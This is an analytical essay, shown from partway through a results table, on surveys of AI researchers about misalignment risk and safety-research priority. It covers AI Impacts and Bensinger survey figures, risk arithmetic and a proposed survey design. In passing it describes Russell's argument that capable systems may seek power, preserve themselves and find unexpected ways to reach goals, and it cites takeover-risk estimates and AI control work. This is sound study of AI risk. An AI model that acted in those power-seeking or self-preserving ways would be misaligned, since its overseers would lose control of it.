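| | Not an important problem | 14% | – |
| | Moderately important | 24% | – |
| | Very important | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Valuable to work on today? | Much less than other problems | 10% | – |
| | Less | 30% | – |
| | As valuable | 33% | – |
| | More | 19% | – |
| | Much more | 8% | – |
| Hard? | Much easier than other problems | 5% | – |
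| | Easier | 9% | – |
| | As hard | 29% | – |
| | Harder | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 26% | 21% |

Researchers took the argument much more seriously in 2022 than in 2016. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2022 these figures had risen to 82% and 60%. Concern did not rise further in 2023, when the share who put the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13% and the share who found it harder than other problems stayed at 57%.

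In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 40% thought it less valuable. Grace and colleagues report the same pattern for 2023. These answers are compatible because a problem can be important and still be a poor use of a researcher's time today.

One possible reason is timing. A researcher who expects very capable machines in the 2060s might prefer to leave the problem to people who will know what those machines look like. If this were the main reason, the pattern should have weakened in 2023, when the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but it seems not to have. Other researchers may avoid the problem because it looks too hard to make progress on, or may think that ordinary work on making AI useful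 will solve it along the way. AI Impacts has released anonymised data that could show whether the people who found the problem hardest also saw the least value in working on it.

The three questions have limits. "Harder than other problems in AI" is a comparison with problems that have been getting easier, and it leaves open whether anyone will solve this one in time. Respondents also had to give one answer to an argument with several parts. Separate answers from 2023 suggest that they accepted some parts more readily than others. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's genie. Of the eleven traits listed, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

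In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues called Russell's argument a formulation of "the alignment problem". The 2025 journal version has a more cautious heading, "Russell's Description of a Key Concern with Highly Advanced AI". The newer label is better because someone can think misaligned AI is a serious problem and still reject Russell's claim that any sufficiently capable system will seek resources.

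### The priority question

The priority question covers a much wider field. AI Impacts defined AI safety research for respondents as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not at making the systems more capable. It gave four examples:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
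- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

In 2023 a random half of respondents saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Respondents then said how much society should prioritise safety research, compared with how much it does now.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
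|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| Less | 8% | 9% | – | – |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | – | – |
| More | 35% | 35% | – | – |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | – | – |
| More or much more | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio. The older figures differ slightly between publications. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 total as 69%, and its page on the 2016 round gives 11% as the share who thought safety research already had too much priority, although the percentages above add up to 13%.

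Nearly all of the change happened between 2016 and 2022. If opinion had stayed the same, the chance of a 19-point difference between groups of 167 and 263 people would be less than one in a thousand. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance, and so could the next rise unless the 2024 group was very large. The small change from 2022 to 2023 is a little surprising, because researchers' forecasts of machine abilities changed a lot in that time. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey a few months before ChatGPT launched and the 2023 survey almost a year after.

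The rise came entirely from the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. The share answering "more" was 35% in both years, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. Some people may have moved from "about the same" to "more" while a similar number moved from "more" to "much more", so these figures don't show that anyone jumped straight from "about the same" to "much more".

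The starting point also moves from round to round, because respondents compare the priority they want with the priority at the time. A researcher who thinks that one AI researcher in twenty should work on safety might answer "much more" when the real figure is one in two hundred, "more" when it is one in forty, and "about the same" once it reaches one in twenty, all without changing her view. The meaning of a constant 70% therefore depends on how safety research changed between rounds. If it grew faster than the rest of AI, respondents must have raised their targets. If it grew more slowly, they may simply have noticed that it was falling behind.

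Support for more safety research also did not imply support for slower AI progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, and 39% chose a faster one.

### What "more" leaves out

Two imaginary researchers, Priya and Viktor, both answer "much more". Priya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2%. She thinks doubling the research effort would halve this risk and, because the field is small, would cost little. Viktor puts the chance at 80% and expects even a hundred times as much research to lower it only to 78%. He still wants the research, because the loss would be so large that reducing its probability by two percentage points is worth nearly any price.

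Priya and Viktor give the same answer to the priority question. Both would also give a low answer to Bensinger's insufficient-research question, but on his misalignment question Priya would answer at most 0.2% and Viktor perhaps as high as 80%. Once the effort had doubled, Priya might switch to "about the same", while Viktor would keep answering "much more" for the rest of his life.

The answers also don't specify an amount. "Much more" could mean twice the present effort or something like the two million researcher-years of Bensinger's comparison world. Priya and Viktor want amounts that differ by a factor of fifty, and the scale can't show that difference.

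Respondents may also want more safety research for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. AI Impacts' definition of safety research includes policy research on the public benefits of AI, which is governance work and need not concern risk. The fifth example, about bias, did not noticeably change the answers. Respondents may already have been including that kind of work, or they may have answered based on the word "safety" without studying the examples.

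Other answers suggest that everyday harms worried many of these researchers more than catastrophe did. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly came seventh in Grace and colleagues' ranking. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the same year, 68% of the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research. The two populations differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

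In 2023, 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts asked in 2016 what the most important misunderstandings were, and 74 people described one. Thirteen thought people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the present rate of progress, and eleven mentioned the belief that AI will control us or come into conflict with us.

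The priority question also lets respondents ask for more safety research without saying what society should do less of, and few people object to more safety if nothing has to be given up for it. For Russell's problem, respondents had to make a comparison with other problems in AI, and only 27% in 2022 thought it more valuable to work on. Part of the gap between 27% and 68% exists because safety research is a broader category than Russell's problem, and the missing trade-off probably explains some of it too. A researcher who thinks Russell's problem is only as valuable as the average AI problem could also consistently want more work on it, if hardly anyone works on it now.

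AI Impacts has a type of question that could put a number on the effect of research effort, but has used it only for AI capabilities. Respondents imagine that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade and estimate how much less progress there would have been. In 2016 the median answer from 71 people was 30% less. A safety version might ask how much the risk of catastrophe would rise if there were half as much safety research over the next decade. Such questions are hard to answer, though. In 2023 Grace and colleagues received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

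### Criticisms of the survey and AI Impacts' replies

The most common criticism is self-selection, since people who already care about AI risk may be more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI. To guard against this, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It offered every participant $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a paid pilot group replied at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. It also sent at least four reminders.

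AI Impacts concedes that some bias remains. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few people stay away because they disagree with the project. Some recipients may recognise the organisers' names, and the invitations link to earlier surveys. AI Impacts mainly argues that these groups are small. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction.

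AI Impacts makes this case mostly for its extinction figures, but similar arithmetic applies to the priority question. If all 492 people who opened the survey and left would have opposed giving safety research more priority, the 70% would fall to about 59%. AI Impacts cites a small informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, but doubts that the share is so high. If all of them were opposed, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the figure would be about 64%.

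A general difference in willingness to reply could bias the result more. If supporters of more safety research were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, 70% among respondents would correspond to 54% among all the researchers invited. The majority would disappear only if supporters were more than 2.3 times as likely to reply. When Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, the largest imbalance was in industry workers, who were only 61% as common among respondents, a ratio of about 1.6. Women and highly cited researchers were also underrepresented. Opinions could affect who replies more than demographics do, but the effect would have to be strong to overturn the majority. The trend would be unaffected only if the effect were about equally strong in every round, which nobody has tested.

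Another criticism is that most respondents have given the long-term future of AI little thought. AI Impacts treats this partly as good news, because only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines will outperform humans, which makes it unlikely that committed activists dominate the sample. But an opinion from someone who has barely considered a subject is weaker evidence about it. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9%, against 5% for those who had thought little), though worry may have led them to think about it more. They did not publish the same comparison for the priority question.

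Lack of prior thought matters less for some of these questions than for others. An AI researcher knows roughly how much attention colleagues pay to safety, so she is fairly well placed to judge whether it should get more than it does now. It is harder to judge how difficult Russell's problem is compared with other problems without having tried to solve it.

Critics also point to framing effects, and Grace and colleagues agree that these are substantial. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, the answer was 17 years away. When it asked for the probability by given years, the answers implied a date 34 years away. AI Impacts varies its wordings and tests new questions on researchers who think aloud as they answer. These are good practices, but the priority question has had only one such test, the added example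 about bias. Nobody has tried a version that mentions a tradeoff or only catastrophic risks. The survey also presents Russell's argument without any of the objections to it, which may make it more persuasive than it would be in an ordinary debate.

Finally, some critics suspect AI Impacts of shaping the survey to please its funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 round. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to bend the results because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the funding goes to respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberate distortion, and the anonymised data and preregistered analysis plan support it. It does less to explain why the survey contains these questions and not others.

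### Specialists and experts asked about catastrophe

In Field's 2025 survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Mentioning catastrophic risks removes one ambiguity in AI Impacts' priority question, since a respondent who cares only about bias or false information has less reason to agree. But saying that researchers should be concerned is weaker than calling for more research, and someone like Priya could agree with it as easily as someone like Viktor.

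Most of the experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's claim that capable systems will preserve themselves and gather resources. AI Impacts explained the claim in plain words, but many respondents who rated Russell's problem were probably judging that claim for the first time.

People who lead AI safety work are far more worried than the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, as specialists in AI risk usually are. In a February 2026 survey of 59 safety leaders, the median probability of human extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, compared with 5% for the next 100 years in the AI Impacts survey.

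The leaders' 25% is a total, so it does not show how much of the risk they think more technical research would remove. They draw on experience that few conference authors have when judging where resources should go. The leaders are also less independent, since they would be among those who benefit from a larger safety budget.

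## What the answers imply about expected research progress

Unlike a single total probability, Bensinger's two questions give some idea of what respondents thought research could achieve, because simple arithmetic turns one person's answers to both into three other probabilities. The arithmetic depends on two assumptions, and it reveals less than it seems to about how much technical safety research respondents expected, how good they thought it would be, and how much of it they thought would come before highly capable AI.

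### From two answers to three probabilities

Let *q1* be a person's answer on insufficient research and *q2* the same person's answer on misalignment. The first assumption is that a huge research effort never turns a good future into a bad one. The second is that *q1* covers only misalignment catastrophes, all of which also count in *q2*. The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. On the research trajectory the person expects, misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability *q2*, so humanity avoids one with probability 1 − *q2*.
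2. By the second assumption, *q1* is the part of *q2* that a huge effort would prevent.
3. By the first assumption, the huge effort adds these cases to the successes and takes none away. Humanity then avoids a misalignment catastrophe with probability 1 − *q2* + *q1*.
4. The remaining risk is *q2* − *q1*.

The means in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* were about 30% and 40%. The average respondent therefore gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe with the research they expected and a 90% chance after a huge effort. The gap between the two answers was uneven across respondents, and for the median respondent it was only five points.

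Five people's answers break the second assumption because their *q1* is higher than their *q2*. For the person who answered (0.1, 0.05), the formula gives an impossible remaining risk of minus 5%. This respondent had counted coordination failures that are not misalignment. Leaving out all five changes the results only slightly, to 63%, 88% and 12%.

Other respondents may have broken the assumption in ways their answers don't show. For example, someone who answered (0.3, 0.4) might have included five percentage points of catastrophes unrelated to misalignment in the 0.3. The huge effort would then prevent only 25 points of misalignment risk, leaving 15% rather than 10%.

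The first assumption could also fail. For instance, safety research can make AI systems more useful and so lead to dangerous ones sooner. Bensinger's comparison world mostly rules this out, since the 200 years of research change nothing else. If it did happen, it too would add to the remaining risk. The means therefore imply at most a 90% chance of success after a huge effort, and at least a 10% remaining risk.

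### Six people who answered 20%

Six respondents gave exactly 0.2 as their answer on insufficient research. Under the two assumptions, their other answers put them in very different positions.

| Answers (*q1*, *q2*) | People | Success with the research they expected | Success after a huge effort | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| (0.2, 0.22) | 1 | 78% | 98% | 2% |
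| (0.2, 0.4) | 2 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 1 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1 | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The respondent who answered (0.2, 0.2) thinks things will probably go well, and that enough research would make this almost certain. People round their answers, so the implied 100% shouldn't be taken literally. The respondent who answered (0.2, 0.9) expects a catastrophe even after two million researcher-years of work.

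The ten people who answered 0.1 on insufficient research vary almost as much. Their answers on misalignment run from 0.05 to 0.5.

### The same answers from different forecasts

Knowing both answers settles how much difference a huge effort would make, but not what research the respondent expects without one. Nobody knows which trajectory humanity will follow, so a careful respondent has to average over several:

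chance of success = sum, over all trajectories, of (probability of the trajectory × chance of success on it)

Suppose there are only two trajectories, a strong research programme and a weak one. Two imaginary researchers, Elif and Marcus, put different numbers into the sum.

| | Chance of a strong programme | Success if strong | Success if weak | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 80% | 70% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% |
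| Marcus | 20% | 80% | 55% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 60% |

If both also think that a huge effort would raise the chance of success to 90%, both answer (0.3, 0.4), which happens to match the survey's means. Yet Elif expects the field to do well and Marcus expects it to do badly. Elif thinks a weak programme would probably end in disaster, while Marcus thinks humanity would more likely than not avoid disaster even with a weak programme.

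Marcus should also want a guarantee of a strong programme more than Elif does, because it would raise Marcus's estimate of the chance of success by twenty points and Elif's by ten. Learning that the programme was weak would lower Elif's estimate from 60% to 20%, but Marcus's only from 60% to 55%.

Some researchers do hold views with this structure. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover under five plans that demand progressively less of companies and governments. The estimate is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk. In Plan D, the next plan up from E, a small team inside a company can use a limited share of the company's computing power to reduce the risk.

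Greenblatt's range is wider than the middle half of the 2021 answers on misalignment, which ran from 15% to 63%. So what a person expects humanity to do can change their estimate as much as estimates differ between colleagues. But his plans vary in political will as well as research, so the range is not an estimate of what research alone would achieve.

### Too little research or a hard problem?

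The 30% mean could reflect pessimism about the safety field, with respondents predicting that researchers would be too few, too slow or not good enough, or it could mostly reflect beliefs about how hard the problem is. Elif and Marcus show how both could contribute to the same number. Each attributes 30 points to insufficient research. A strong programme would avert ten of Elif's points and twenty of Marcus's, and only the huge effort would avert the rest.

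A high *q1* by itself is weak evidence that a respondent is pessimistic about the field, because the comparison world is so extreme. A respondent could expect safety research to grow tenfold, be very pleased with that growth, and still think that two million researcher-years would prevent many more catastrophes.

Some people hold one of the two views in nearly pure form. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that current methods depend on human supervision and will fail once AI systems surpass their supervisors, and that research is not on track to fix this. Its writer still calls the problem solvable. Someone with this view should give a substantial *q1* and a small remaining risk.

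A commenter on a 2025 LessWrong post takes the opposite view, that reliably aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. The commenter wants China and the United States to jointly enforce a permanent worldwide halt. Someone with that view should give a *q1* close to zero, however little research they expect.

Most of the 2021 respondents fall between these positions, and their answers allow a partial test. The eighteen people who gave misalignment at least a 50% chance averaged 70% on that question, and the other twenty-five averaged 19%. If the first group were more worried only because they expected little research, the two groups should agree about the comparison world, where research is plentiful. They nearly agree, with the remaining risk averaging 16% in the more worried group and 6% in the other. One respondent, who answered (0.2, 0.9), accounts for four of the 16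 points.

About four fifths of the disagreement disappears when both groups imagine a huge research effort. The groups therefore disagree mainly about whether people will do as much research as the problem needs, and hardly at all about whether the problem can be solved or whether anyone would use the solution. The worried group may expect less research, or it may think more is necessary.

The second explanation seems more likely. The field was small in 2021, and its members could all see roughly how many people worked in it and who paid them, so it would be odd if their expectations about staffing differed wildly. It was much harder to observe how much research the problem needed, so there was more room to disagree about that. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

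One 2021 comment does suggest pessimism about the field itself. The MIRI researcher who answered (0.5, 0.7) was imagining research that was only "much better", an improvement well short of Bensinger's scenario. If that improvement would avert most of the risk, the researcher must have expected the actual research to go rather badly.

More direct evidence came three years later, when AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). A companion article, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that these researchers generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Their most common response to a statement that research was on track to succeed before AGI was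 "somewhat disagree".

The researchers were fairly clearly pessimistic about the overall trajectory. But a researcher can disagree that research is "on track" because progress is slow, because the problem is enormous, or because AGI is three years away. The complaint about narrow coverage is more useful because it concerns the quality of the research rather than the problem.

### The objection to single risk numbers

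Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects to asking people for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (August 2025) reproduces his reasons. He thinks the useful quantity is the risk given some action, and that people who give the same number may have very different models of the world. He also thinks that most people lack the training to express such a probability meaningfully, and that in practice people use the number like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

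Elif and Marcus give the same number but have different models behind it. The post recommends separating how hard it is to get through the arrival of superintelligence safely from how competently humanity will go about it, because a single number combines the two. At a minimum, it suggests asking for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, as well as the overall risk. It also reproduces Bensinger's two questions as an earlier attempt at a better breakdown.

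Several commenters defended giving numerical probabilities. One said the probabilities they actually use are conditional on facts about misalignment and on the strategy for reducing the risk, and that they constantly compare worlds resembling Plan A with worlds resembling Plan D. This is a good reply to the first half of Yudkowsky's case, that a number mixes forecasts of human behaviour with beliefs about AI, because specifying the behaviour in the question removes most of the mixing.

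Conditional questions don't help respondents who have no practice in estimating probabilities, since they are no better at estimating four than one. Another commenter pointed out that nobody will build superintelligence with *present* techniques, so a question that assumes them may greatly overstate the risk, and people will later quote the answer without its condition. Respondents can also interpret the same condition differently, as they did in 2021 when they disagreed about what else would change in a world that made a huge research effort.

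Yudkowsky's replacement question has similar problems. One commenter asked whose policy he meant, and why a single policy should be both necessary and sufficient when several partial ones might work together. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10% or 0%. Unlike a bare percentage, his question makes people describe a trajectory, but without a probability attached, readers can't tell how much the described policy is supposed to reduce the risk.

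### What has happened to the research since 2021

Nobody appears to have asked researchers Bensinger's two questions again. In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart on which people could mark their views, but the August 2025 post describes it as too complex for anything except an occasional, high-effort survey. The 2020 and 2021 answers are therefore still the ones to cite, though several things they depended on have changed.

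The 2021 answers were averages over the ways the future could go. Some of that future has now happened, so even a respondent who has not changed their mind about anything should give a different answer today.

The amount of research has grown, though how much depends on what one counts. The 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes a project that used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, based on its title and abstract.

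| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold. By one estimate, the number of full-time-equivalent technical researchers at organisations that focus on AI safety only doubled, from about 300 to about 600. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page uses a far broader definition, under which the United States alone produced 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024. Under that definition, annual output over the period grew by only 66% in the United States and by 365% in China.

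These figures can all be right. The headcount leaves out academics and company researchers who do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation, and they seem to account for most of the growth in papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences were connected to an organisation or funder on the project's list of safety groups, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the project estimates that it missed around 10% of such connections.

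This matters for the 2020 question about three communities ending their safety work, since they would take a much smaller share of conference papers with them today than they would have then. (How much of the *important* research they would take is another matter, and conference papers leave out a lot of what they write.)

A paper count is also weak evidence of whether the research is good, as Bensinger's condition requires. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 are about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about controlling systems that may be misaligned. The project did not score how much each paper bears on existential risk, because it found language models poor at judging that.

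This growth does not bring the world close to Bensinger's comparison world. If the number of technical researchers grew by 21% a year to reach 620 in 2025, as the headcount roughly suggests, they have done about 3,600 researcher-years of work so far, less than a five-hundredth of two million. At the same growth rate, the total would pass two million in 2059, or in 2050 if the headcount missed four out of five researchers.

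AI systems that do alignment research could bring that date forward by a lot, in a role similar to that of Bensinger's emulated researchers. One of the main debates at the February 2026 meeting where organisers surveyed the 59 safety leaders was whether this is a real strategy or merely a hope. An emulated human expert would at least have human motives, but people would have to trust AI researchers before finishing the research on how to trust them.

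More researchers also may not mean more research before AGI, because the time available may have shrunk. Five hundred people working for thirty years do 15,000 researcher-years of work, but 1,500 people working for six years do only 9,000. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Someone who in 2021 expected a small field to have decades left could reasonably conclude today that the trajectory has got worse, even though the field is several times larger.

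Some researchers have also changed their beliefs about how difficult alignment is. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes waning support for the idea that humanity must get alignment right on the first attempt. It quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment "much easier than expected". He argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model will suddenly give its owner overwhelming power, so people can fail many times and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and others still fear that there won't be time for this. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the research people were going to do anyway is more likely to be enough, and both answers should fall.

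The people have changed as well. In 2021, 15 of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation worked at FHI or MIRI. FHI closed in 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy around the same time.

Today's leaders also don't see technical research as the most obvious gap. In the February 2026 survey, 58 of them each picked up to three of fourteen areas as most needing significantly more resources. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, while advocacy and policy work came near the top. The leaders may think technical research now has enough people, or that most of the remaining risk is that nobody will use its results. Several 2021 respondents also worried that results would go unused.

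### Questions that would separate effort from its effect

*Safety timelines*, an earlier attempt to ask about progress directly, had experts estimate how long it would take to solve alignment. The hope was that comparing alignment progress with progress towards AGI would help people decide when deployment is safe. But an estimate of how long a problem will take depends on how much effort the expert expects it to receive. A problem that needs 20,000 researcher-years takes twenty years with 1,000 people and five years with 4,000.

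A better survey would ask about the amount of research and its effect separately. Five questions would be enough.

1. How many researcher-years of good technical safety research will people complete before the first AGI? Spread 100% over three ranges: under 10,000, from 10,000 to 50,000, and over 50,000.
2. For each range, how likely is a catastrophe from misalignment if that is how much research people do?
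3. Take the same futures again. How likely would the catastrophe be if someone had raised the amount of research to over 50,000 researcher-years and nothing else had changed?
4. How likely would it be with two million researcher-years?
5. Of the risk that remains after question 4, how much comes from solutions that nobody uses, how much from solutions too costly for a competitive company to adopt, and how much from there being no solution?

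Question 2 covers the total risk, while question 3 covers only the effect of safety research. The difference matters because futures with a lot of safety research probably also have more cautious governments and more time before AGI, so they are safer partly for reasons that extra research would not bring about.

Here is how an imaginary respondent, Nadia, might fill in the first four.

| Research before AGI (researcher-years) | Chance of this amount | Catastrophe if this happens | If raised to over 50,000 | If raised to two million |
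|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Over 50,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 43% | 26.5% | 12% |

Each average weights the rows by their chances, so the first is 0.5 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 43%. Nadia would answer Bensinger's two questions (0.31, 0.43), because a huge effort would lower her estimate of the risk from 43% to 12%. Her fuller answers divide the 43 points into three parts. An ambitious but imaginable programme would avert 16.5 points, only the two-million-year effort would avert another 14.5, and 12 would remain whatever researchers did.

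Only the 16.5 points reflect pessimism about the field, because they arise from how much less Nadia expects people to do than they could. The 14.5 points reflect difficulty. Without question 3, a reader might have subtracted the 10% in the bottom row from her 43% and concluded that a strong programme would avert 33 points, twice what she believes.

The drawback is that Nadia has to supply twelve numbers before she reaches question 5, and some of the 2021 respondents spent only a few minutes on two. A survey of busy people would have to drop the middle range or pay for an hour of each respondent's time. It should also define "good research" and "AGI", or answers to question 1 will differ partly because respondents interpret the terms differently.

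Question 1 is the only question in these surveys whose answers can be checked against events. If it also asked for the total by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, anyone could compare the forecasts with counts of researchers a few years later. Respondents who had badly misjudged the amount of research in their own field would then have a reason to revise the risk estimates that depended on their forecasts.
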